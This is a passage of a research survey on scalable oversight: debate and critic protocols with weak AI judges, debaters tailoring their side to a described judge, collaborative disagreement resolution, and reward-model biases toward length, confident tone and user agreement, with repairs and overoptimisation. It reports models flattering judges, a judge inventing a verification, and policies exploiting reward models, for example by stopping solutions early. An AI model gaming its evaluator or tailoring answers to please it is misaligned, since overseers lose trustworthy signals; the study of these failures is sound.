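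The problems were 976 programming tasks graded by hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured cells. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post about these experiments, that the team wanted tasks with known answers so that it could check the judge's labels.

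A faulty answer key can badly distort the results. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90 per cent of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the answer. The team blamed mistakes in the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test checked for one day fewer. The debaters wrote code that followed the instructions, the judge accepted it, and the test marked it wrong.

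The main measure is macro-F1, which suits situations where right answers outnumber wrong ones. It starts from two numbers for each label. For the label "wrong", precision $P$ is the share of answers the judge calls wrong that really are wrong, and recall $R$ is the share of all wrong answers that the judge calls wrong. Their combination is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 61 per cent of the puzzles, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be about 61 per cent accurate. Its $F_1$ would be about 0.76 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", giving a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

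Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself in a sample of transcripts with correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points (95 per cent interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
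| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The gain from debate for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's instructions, which originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. This sceptical wording led the judge to reject many correct answers. When the team removed these instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

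A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a judge can raise its macro-F1 by giving a balanced mix of verdicts, even if it is guessing. The team replied that a judge that guessed, but gave each verdict as often as the real judge did in the larger Qwen pairing, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference accounts for about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in all three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

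Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The team reports that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in these pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts. The published accuracy figures imply that the acceptance rate for wrong answers alone fell by roughly 23 to 28 points.

The critic's effect also depended on how the judge behaved without it. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected many correct answers. Adding the critic's opening speech raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones. The larger Qwen judge accepted many wrong answers when it saw only the answer, and adding the speech lowered that acceptance rate by 35 points.

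### Checking the critic or taking its word

The team found that debate helped when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the answer, provided the judge also verified what the critic said. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this ability alone didn't predict whether debate would help.

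Elasky and colleagues give an example of each kind of judge. One programming task asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, but the proposer's program rejected $s$ only if it was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs, found that it worked and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail, the judge derived the minimum itself, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

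The judge did some checking in both cases, but without the critic it checked inputs on which the faulty program worked. The critic identified where the judge should check, as the challenger does in the theoretical protocols.

The other example shows that a judge can make up a result while appearing to verify the code. The gpt-oss critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote in the row for zero that the program handled this case separately. The program had no such line, but the judge rejected the criticism with high confidence, even though it had access to the code.

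The gpt-oss judge checked much less often when a critic was present. Its rate of checking in correct verdicts fell from 82 per cent in consultancy to 31 per cent in debate, and to 16 per cent when it saw only the critic's opening speech. Its macro-F1 barely changed. We would expect this if the judge trusted the critic instead of checking for itself, and the critic was about as reliable as the judge.

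However, high rates of checking don't prove that the checks decided the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The revised version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong, even though this judge checked in nearly all the correct verdicts reviewed. The team concludes that its judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic.

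Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger 122B model raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. With the simpler instructions as well, debate's advantage shrank to 1.9 points, which could be chance. A judge that mostly passes on the critic's opinion would produce nearly constant debate results like these.

Other explanations are possible. A good critic's mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where the judge would also do badly alone. The critics' mistakes were also mostly failures to object to a wrong answer, so the judge had no false criticism to refute and no hint about where to look. A swap test, which attaches the same criticism to a sound program and to a faulty one, would help separate these explanations.

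The team cautions that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In every pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Greater ability might produce better critics, more checking and better verdicts, even if the checking doesn't improve the verdicts.

Later results on mathematics complicate the rule. Debate raised accuracy by 5 points over consultancy for the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code. But the judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy. The proposer's speeches had made the judge worse, and debate only prevented this. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the judge did better seeing only the answer (0.625) than after debate (0.575). Mathematics was also an awkward test because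 the models sometimes reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could be right about the reasoning even when the answer matched the answer key.

### One criticism is enough

Rebuttals didn't help. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and their verdicts agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The 2024 experiment also found no significant difference between one round and three. To label answers to problems like these, it seems enough to have one critic check the answer and then show the judge the answer and the critique.

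This is consistent with the theory, in which more rounds let a judge settle larger questions. A failing input refutes a program in one step, so further rounds had nothing to narrow down. Longer tasks might need more rounds. Models might also learn to use rebuttals better if trained on debates, which neither experiment tried.

The missing training matters even more for persuasion. The critic was free to agree and wasn't rewarded for changing the judge's mind. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said that this made the protocol more like a grader with extra steps than an adversarial debate, and the team accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a good second opinion, but not what the judge would do if the critic had learned which objections the judge tends to believe, sound or not. Such a critic could mislead the judge, because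 persuasive wording unrelated to correctness can raise the scores that model judges give to wrong mathematical solutions.

Each judge also came from the same family as its critic. Models from the same family may find each other's explanations easy to follow, but they may also overlook the same mistakes, which would make a critic's approval weaker evidence. Another commenter suggested pairing models from different families, and the team planned to try it.

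### Choosing the side the judge favours

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters adapt to what they know about a judge. The study used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

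Carro and colleagues first asked each model for its view several times and in different words, and kept only the questions on which all four models were consistent. They then told a model that it would have to convince a judge, described the judge and let the model choose a side. They wrote each description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

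All four models often abandoned their earlier view when Carro and colleagues described a judge who would favour the other side. They rarely did so when asked to convince a judge who wasn't described, so the description caused the switching, and the instruction to convince a judge was not enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent didn't reliably reduce switching.

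This is direct evidence of tailoring to a judge, and a short description was enough to produce it without any training. It also weakens the assumption in open debate and open consultancy that a model's choice of side reflects what it believes. If the model knows the judge's opinions, its choice may reflect those instead. But the evidence is limited to questions without right answers, and models might be less willing to defend a plain falsehood.

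We also can't tell from this experiment whether the tailoring would have worked. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the person described. It chose the same side of a question 78 to 86 per cent of the time, regardless of the format or which models were arguing, so its own opinion of the dilemma probably decided many verdicts.

That may also explain why models won more often when they defended their original view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge is also a language model, and it may have shared the debaters' original views on many of the questions. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which view the debater held, it preferred those that went against the debater's own view and found them clearer and more relevant, even though models won less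 often when they argued that side.

Debaters who spoke second won significantly more often in five of the six match-ups between models. This may be because the second speaker could answer everything the first had said and had the last word. The choice of sides may also have contributed. The first speaker chose its side after reading about the judge and often switched away from its original view, which left the second speaker to defend the side that the real judge may have preferred. Assigning sides at random, and having the same model open from each side, would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of this choice.

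The 2024 experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the speakers took turns and debates where they spoke at the same time. The two results are compatible because the judges in that experiment often favoured one position, and the effects of such a bias can cancel out when accuracy is averaged, as the effects of a cue can.

### Letting the debaters settle it

If debaters adapt their case to the judge because they have to win, one remedy is to stop asking them to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow a method from mediation between people. Two strong models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they discuss it for up to five turns:

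1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
2. Each reconsiders how confident it is in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The discussion stops when they agree, and a weaker judge reads it and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, the same models had to defend their first answers to the end. Jiang and colleagues also tried "double consultancy", in which the two models argue separately and the judge reads both arguments. The researchers used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

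On average, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0 per cent after double consultancy and 49.2 per cent after debate. Without help, they were right 19.6 per cent of the time. Since one of the two debaters was always right, judges did no better after debate than if they had picked a debater by tossing a coin. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. Its average advantage was 21.3 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and 4.3 points for the other pair of models.

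The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The two models reached agreement on all but about a dozen questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. It therefore accepted wrong answers when the models agreed on them, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A developer who ignored the judge and always used the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the protocol.

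Discussion can also destroy useful information. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 63.6 per cent of its disagreements with GPT-4o. Judges were right only 38 or 39 per cent of the time after the two models had discussed these questions, compared with 57 or 58 per cent after reading separate arguments. Claude must often have given up a correct answer. Separate answers show the judge that the models disagree, which agreement after a discussion can hide.

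In a comparison of three judges of differing strength, the weakest did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, while the other two did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can follow both sides of an argument and learn from the conflict. This fits the experiments with critics, where only judges capable enough to check an objection gained from doing so.

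Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason honestly. They acknowledge that if the models don't, disagreement resolution is about as vulnerable as debate. Telling models to seek the truth removes the incentive to persuade only if developers don't train them on the judge's verdict. Rewarding both models whenever the judge accepted their answer would restore that incentive, because they would gain by agreeing on whatever the judge was likely to accept, and neither would have a reason to object.

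## What reward models respond to in fixed answers

A reward model returns only a number, so researchers need tests like the swap test to find out what the number depends on. A language-model judge can also write out its reasoning, which researchers can compare with its verdict.

### Fitting a score to preferences

To fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, developers take a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small "head", usually a single linear layer. The head turns the model's internal representation of the question and answer into a score $r(q,a)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

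$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid q)=\sigma\big(r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. If $a_w$ is the preferred answer and $a_l$ the rejected one, this means minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(q,a_w)-r(q,a_l)\big)$$

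Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one question would leave those differences unchanged, so scores for answers to different questions need not be comparable.

Correctness doesn't appear in this expression either. If longer answers win more often than shorter ones, a score that rises with length predicts the labels better, and training will tend to produce such a score. The same is true of any other feature that the language model represents and that correlates with being preferred.

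An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose raters choose a right answer over an equally long wrong one 73 per cent of the time. Between two answers that are both right or both wrong, they choose the one that is 100 words longer 60 per cent of the time. The logarithms of these odds are about 1.0 and 0.4, so a reward model that fits the raters well could have the score

$$r=1.0\,c+0.4\,\ell$$

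where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a right one gains 1.2 for its length and loses 1.0 for its error. It leads by 0.2, and the model predicts that raters will prefer it with probability $\sigma(0.2)\approx0.55$. Any wrong answer that is more than 250 words longer outscores the right one.

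The bias in this example came from the labels. The reward model predicts the raters' judgments accurately, and would predict them less accurately if it ignored length. But length can also affect the score when raters don't care about it. If right answers in the data happen to be longer, and the reward model can't identify them directly, it can use length as a proxy for correctness.

### Five reward models and four cues

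Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers that stayed the same throughout each test. Three belong to the Skywork family, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is a much older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

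The length test used one right and one wrong solution to each school mathematics problem, taken from a language model's many attempts. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote the right solutions at greater length, to 477 words on average. A reward model that ignored length would choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether the right solution was the original or the longer version.

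The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. The agreement test added a sentence to the question in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It used only questions on which the reward model scored the right option highest without that sentence.

| Reward model | Right solution wins (%) | Right solution wins when lengthened (%) | Lengthened, after correction (%) | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges, before and after correction (points) | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion (%) |
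|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4, −3.6 | 63.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6, −1.5 | 43.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1, 1.8 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6, 0.5 | 58.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1, 0.8 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it appeared to be good at mathematics when the right ones were longer. The four newer models show the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now often choose a short wrong solution over a long right one. AllenAI's model lost 25 points when the right solutions were longer. Fein and colleagues lengthened only the right solutions, so they ran only half of a swap test. Lengthening the wrong solutions instead would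 presumably have made the newer models look better than they are, and DeBERTa look worse.

A judge who can't check an answer may reasonably mark it down for hedging, because people who say they are unsure are probably wrong more often than people who don't. But the reward models also penalised hedging when they had ranked the answers wrongly and doubt was warranted. On MMLU, the test of factual knowledge, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of a right answer to the hedged one 99.7 per cent of the time when it had ranked right above wrong, and 98.6 per cent of the time when it hadn't. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound sure regardless of how likely its answers were to be right.

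The reward models also responded to the position of the right answer in a list of options. DeBERTa's accuracy on school mathematics had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the four positions. The newer models varied by about 8 to 17 points on the same questions and by at most about 5 on MMLU.

Agreement with the user was common in all five models, although the 63 per cent for DeBERTa probably overstates the effect. Each model was tested on questions where it had first chosen the right answer. DeBERTa has little knowledge, so many of its right choices were lucky guesses that any added sentence might have changed. Even when the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa moved away from it about 40 per cent of the time. The effect is clearer in AllenAI's model, which kept the right answer 99.6 per cent of the time when the user suggested it, but switched to a wrong answer 58 per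 cent of the time when the user suggested that instead.

Formatting can matter as much as length. RM-Bench tests how well reward models cope with differences in style. The better answer is presented more elaborately in its easy part, and the worse answer is in its hard part. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report that a reward model with 70 billion parameters was right 92.8 per cent of the time on the easy part and 52.4 per cent on the hard part. Two much smaller models scored 87 and 88 per cent on the easy part and 46 and 50 per cent on the hard part, so all three were about as accurate as random guessing on the hard part.

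### Removing a direction

The corrections in the table use the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers $h$ that the head converts into the score. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over many long solutions and over many short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that roughly stands for "long". They then removed this component from every answer:

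$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the head is linear, so that $r=w\cdot h$ for some weights $w$, the corrected score is

$$r'=r-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

The correction therefore subtracts the answer's component along the "long" direction, multiplied by the weight the head gives that direction, and it needs no retraining. In the invented example, if length and correctness had separate directions, the correction would remove the 0.4 per 100 words and leave the 1.0 for being right. The right answer would then win with probability 0.73, however long the wrong one was.

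The correction worked almost completely for hedging. With it, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of a right answer 65 per cent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 34 per cent of the time when it hadn't. So the model contained some information about which answers to trust, but the penalty on hedging had hidden it. For length, the correction closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models but little of it in Skywork Llama 8B. DeBERTa's variation with position on school mathematics fell from 28 points to 4, but two of the Skywork models hardly changed.

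Removing a cue doesn't give a reward model the knowledge it lacks. After the correction for length, DeBERTa chose the right solution slightly less than half the time, whether that solution was long or short. Its earlier success on long solutions had come from their length.

The correction also made little difference when the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points, because their scores already varied little with length among answers to the same question.

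The correction worked poorly on the models' tendency to agree with the user. On the BigBench questions, it reduced harmful agreement, where Skywork Qwen 8B gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But it also reduced useful agreement, where the model accepted the user's right answer when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. With AllenAI's model on school mathematics, useful agreement fell from 96 to 28 per cent and harmful agreement rose from 76 to 89 per cent.

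To see why, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the reward models' representations. In paired comparisons, the classifiers could tell a long solution from a short one 84 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. They could tell agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one only 49 to 77 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong. Agreeing is a mistake only when the user is wrong, so a correction would have to depend on the right answer to the question, and a single direction for agreement doesn't contain that information.

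Fein and colleagues place a fifth bias, towards the style of particular language models, in the same resistant group. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This could be a shared bias, or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could write better answers than some of the other models. Unlike the length test, this test didn't hold quality fixed.

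### When length is a reason

The same doubt applies to length outside mathematics. If someone asks why leaves change colour, an answer that explains the fading of chlorophyll may be less useful than a longer one that also names the pigments that then become visible. Fein and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues, who separate a response's desirability from its information density and conclude that a spurious correlation alone can't explain length bias.

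Suppose that in the invented example half of the 0.4 per 100 words reflects useful content, which raters were right to reward. The bias is then 0.2 per 100 words. Removing the full 0.4 would leave informative answers scored too low. Subtracting 0.6 would make the reward model deduct 0.2 for every extra 100 words, so a short wrong answer would outscore any right answer that is more than 500 words longer. The newer models in the length test make this kind of mistake.

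A developer therefore can't determine how much to subtract from the correlation between length and reward alone. On RewardBench 2, the correction cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07, apparently a success. The same correction raised the correlation for AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as undoing an excessive penalty on long answers. The correction might equally have introduced a new bias towards length, and the model's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent.

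The correlation between length and reward also depends on which answers are compared. Hard questions need long answers, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't make scores comparable across questions, so a correlation over all questions mixes the effect of length with differences between questions. Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. On a set of everyday requests, the earlier method reduced the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between, the correlation averaged 0.12 in absolute value, slightly more than the 0.10 without correction.

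Mathematics avoids part of the problem because a correct solution stays correct at any length. But the instruction for lengthening the solutions was to add more explanation and context, which a pupil might want, so we can't call a reward model wrong for preferring either version of a correct solution. The length test counts the cases where the model ranks a wrong solution above one of the correct versions, which is clearly an error.

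### Freezing neurons or splitting the representation

Two other repairs are described in terms of cause and effect, but they require very different knowledge of the bias. The method of Shinoda and colleagues requires a developer to name each cue and supply a formula for measuring it. They chose five cues: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of words in the answer that also appear in the question. For each cue, they looked for neurons, single numbers inside the network, whose values rose or fell with the cue's measure over 500 benchmark examples. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median value over those examples.

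Ordinarily, a reward model compares $r(x_1,m(x_1))$ with $r(x_2,m(x_2))$, where $x$ is a question with an answer and $m(x)$ is the activity of the chosen neurons. The repair compares

$$r(x_1,m^*)\quad\text{with}\quad r(x_2,m^*)$$

where $m^*$ is the same for both answers. The aim is to find out how the scores would compare if the two answers had the same length and formatting. This works only as far as those neurons carry the cue and nothing else. If a neuron also responds to the amount of information, freezing it removes that too, and if other neurons carry length as well, the bias remains.

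In an example about autumn leaves, a reward model called FsfairX gave a score of −3.0312 to a long, well-formatted answer that invented an "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short, correct answer. After the repair, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625. The order changed, but the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the false answer fell only from 50.4 to 48.4 per cent.

The repair also had little effect on benchmark accuracy. On pairs where the better answer was the shorter one, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93 to 78.02 per cent, while subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character raised it to 85.12 per cent. Over all pairs, accuracy rose from 86.68 to 86.80 per cent with the repair and to 89.67 per cent with the character penalty. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, the repair slightly lowered the accuracy of both reward models that Shinoda and colleagues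 tested.

They argue that the repair avoids a trade-off. The character penalty lowered FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer, from 95.14 to 93.45 per cent, while the repair raised it to 95.25. The trade-off was much larger with the method by Huang and colleagues. On RM-Bench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent on the hard part but lowered it from 88 to 60 on the easy part, which suggests that it turned a bias towards elaborate answers into one against them. But a repair can also avoid harm by changing little. In FsfairX, the repair froze fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and the model chose the longer answer in 63 per cent of new comparisons both before and after. In the other reward model, GRM, it froze 1.7 per cent of the neurons, and the share of comparisons in which the model chose the longer answer fell from 55 to 52 per cent.

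Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ask the developer to name no cue at all. Their method, CausalRM, needs only the preference labels, but it also needs a new round of training. It splits the representation $h$ into two shorter lists of numbers. The head sees only the first list, which is meant to hold the causes of the preference, and the second is meant to hold everything else. Three further pressures shape the split during training:

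1. A penalty on the information in each list keeps the first one from simply copying $h$.
2. A decoder has to reconstruct $h$ from both lists together, so the model can't just discard what the head doesn't use.
3. An adversary tries to predict the preference from the second list, and training changes the lists to make the adversary fail.

On fixed pairs, CausalRM was somewhat more accurate than a standard reward model. It scored 70.1 per cent on mathematics, compared with 67.9 for the standard model, and 72.3 on dialogue, compared with 70.6. The gains were slightly larger on data from other sources.

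The split doesn't define a cue in the way this kind of repair needs, because preference labels alone don't show which of the things raters rewarded they should have rewarded. The adversary pushes anything that predicts the preference out of the second list. If raters favour long answers, length predicts the preference, so it belongs in the first list with correctness.

CausalRM did better in one experiment than this reasoning suggests. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 16 times out of 17. In the test, preferred and rejected answers had the phrase equally often. The standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7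 points. The training objective doesn't obviously explain why CausalRM ignored such a good predictor, so it is hard to say which other cues it would ignore.

A fixed opening phrase has nothing to do with the user's opinion, although Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophantic bias. The phrase is closer to the exclamation marks that Shinoda and colleagues count than to the agreement that Fein and colleagues couldn't remove. Among correct mathematical solutions, CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than the standard model's did. That comparison covers different questions, so some of the variation in the standard model's scores may come from the questions.

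### Criteria that people can read

In the invented example, anyone can see that the score pays 0.4 for every 100 words, because the formula says so. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model that developers can inspect in this way. They started from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, and had a language model turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum

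$$r_\beta(x,y)=\beta^{\mathsf T}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ lists the 89 grades that response $y$ to prompt $x$ received, and $\beta$ lists their weights.

The weights came from rankings by three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the constitution and ranked sets of responses by how well they followed it. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a separate reward model to each set of rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that handles more than two answers.

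The grader tested for sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from a prompt about a poem, getting a new response and checking whether the judgement of the poem had changed. This comparison was needed because an observer can't tell from praise alone whether it is flattery; the poem may be good.

The constitution tells the model not to be sycophantic, and the ranking models were given it. Even so, the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, while the weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Clear criteria therefore made the bias in Gemma's labels visible but didn't keep it out of the reward. The positive sign needs some caution, because each weight measures a criterion's effect after accounting for 88 other, partly overlapping criteria. If Gemma's rankings favoured warm responses and the other criteria captured warmth poorly, the sycophancy weight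 could partly reflect warmth.

Gaebler and colleagues tried two remedies. The main one was to subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the score, use the new score to choose among existing responses, and train the language models on the chosen ones. They then measured how much higher a model rated the same text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. As the penalty grew, this gap shrank substantially in all three models, even for arguments, a type of text not used in the training. Some of the gap remained at the largest penalty, partly because the grades contain errors.

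Their other remedy was to refit the weights with sign constraints, so that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight and no desirable one a negative weight. They exempted the two criteria for political argument, and report qualitatively similar results with this version. The constraint does less than a penalty, though. Where the labels favour sycophancy, as Gemma's did, the constrained weight would probably end up at zero, so sycophancy would neither raise nor lower the reward directly. The labels' preference for sycophancy could still affect the reward through overlapping criteria, and optimisation can shift from a corrected bias to an uncorrected one.

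A short list of criteria can also prevent a reward model from learning a bias that none of the criteria capture. Gaebler and colleagues had a model recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, and altered the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. One criterion records whether the person's gender affected the recommendation, but no criterion records which gender was matched with which job. Language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the labels became more biased, while those trained with the readable criteria changed little. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Gaebler and colleagues fitted the readable model to 200 altered pairs and unaltered rankings from other tasks, but fitted the ordinary reward models to 400 altered pairs alone.

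### Answers written to raise the score

Tests on fixed answers can show that a reward model responds to a cue, and roughly how strongly. But whoever wrote the answers wasn't trying to exploit that reward model. Most pairs in a benchmark might differ in length by a few hundred words at most, while a policy can write as much as its limits allow. In the invented example, a wrong answer that is 2,000 words longer than a right one gains 8 points for its length and loses 1 for its error, so the reward model would prefer it with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The test would include no pair like this. The policy can also discover features that the testers didn't think to measure.

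For comparison, Yang and colleagues tested InfoRM, an earlier kind of reward model that compresses the representation without splitting it. On fixed pairs of mathematical solutions, InfoRM was almost as accurate as a standard reward model, with 66.1 against 67.9 per cent on familiar data and 82.5 against 83.0 per cent on other collections. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from a model that solved 80 per cent of the problems in the other collections. The policy trained with the standard reward model solved 83 per cent of those problems, and the one trained with InfoRM solved 50 per cent.

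The policy trained with InfoRM had learned to stop its solutions early, often without giving the final answer in the required box, and the grader counted these as wrong. InfoRM's predicted reward diverged from the real results as training went on. The fixed pairs from the other collections paired correct solutions with incorrect ones written by a different model, CodeLlama-7B. A reward model could score well on those pairs without having to judge a solution that stopped before its answer.

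## What models learn when trained to please a judge

Training against a judge can make its rare mistakes common. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand has an oddity that gets it the top score. Testers who check two hundred answers will probably never see one. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a policy writes $n$ answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The answer it keeps has the oddity with probability $1-0.999^n$, which is 1.6 per cent for 16 answers and 63 per cent for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can increase the rate further, because whenever an odd answer gets a high reward, training makes similar answers more likely. An oddity that first appeared in one answer in a thousand can become the policy's normal behaviour.

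### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising answers for a reward model's score affects their quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

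They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the policy's answers are now with how likely they were under the initial policy $\pi_0$:

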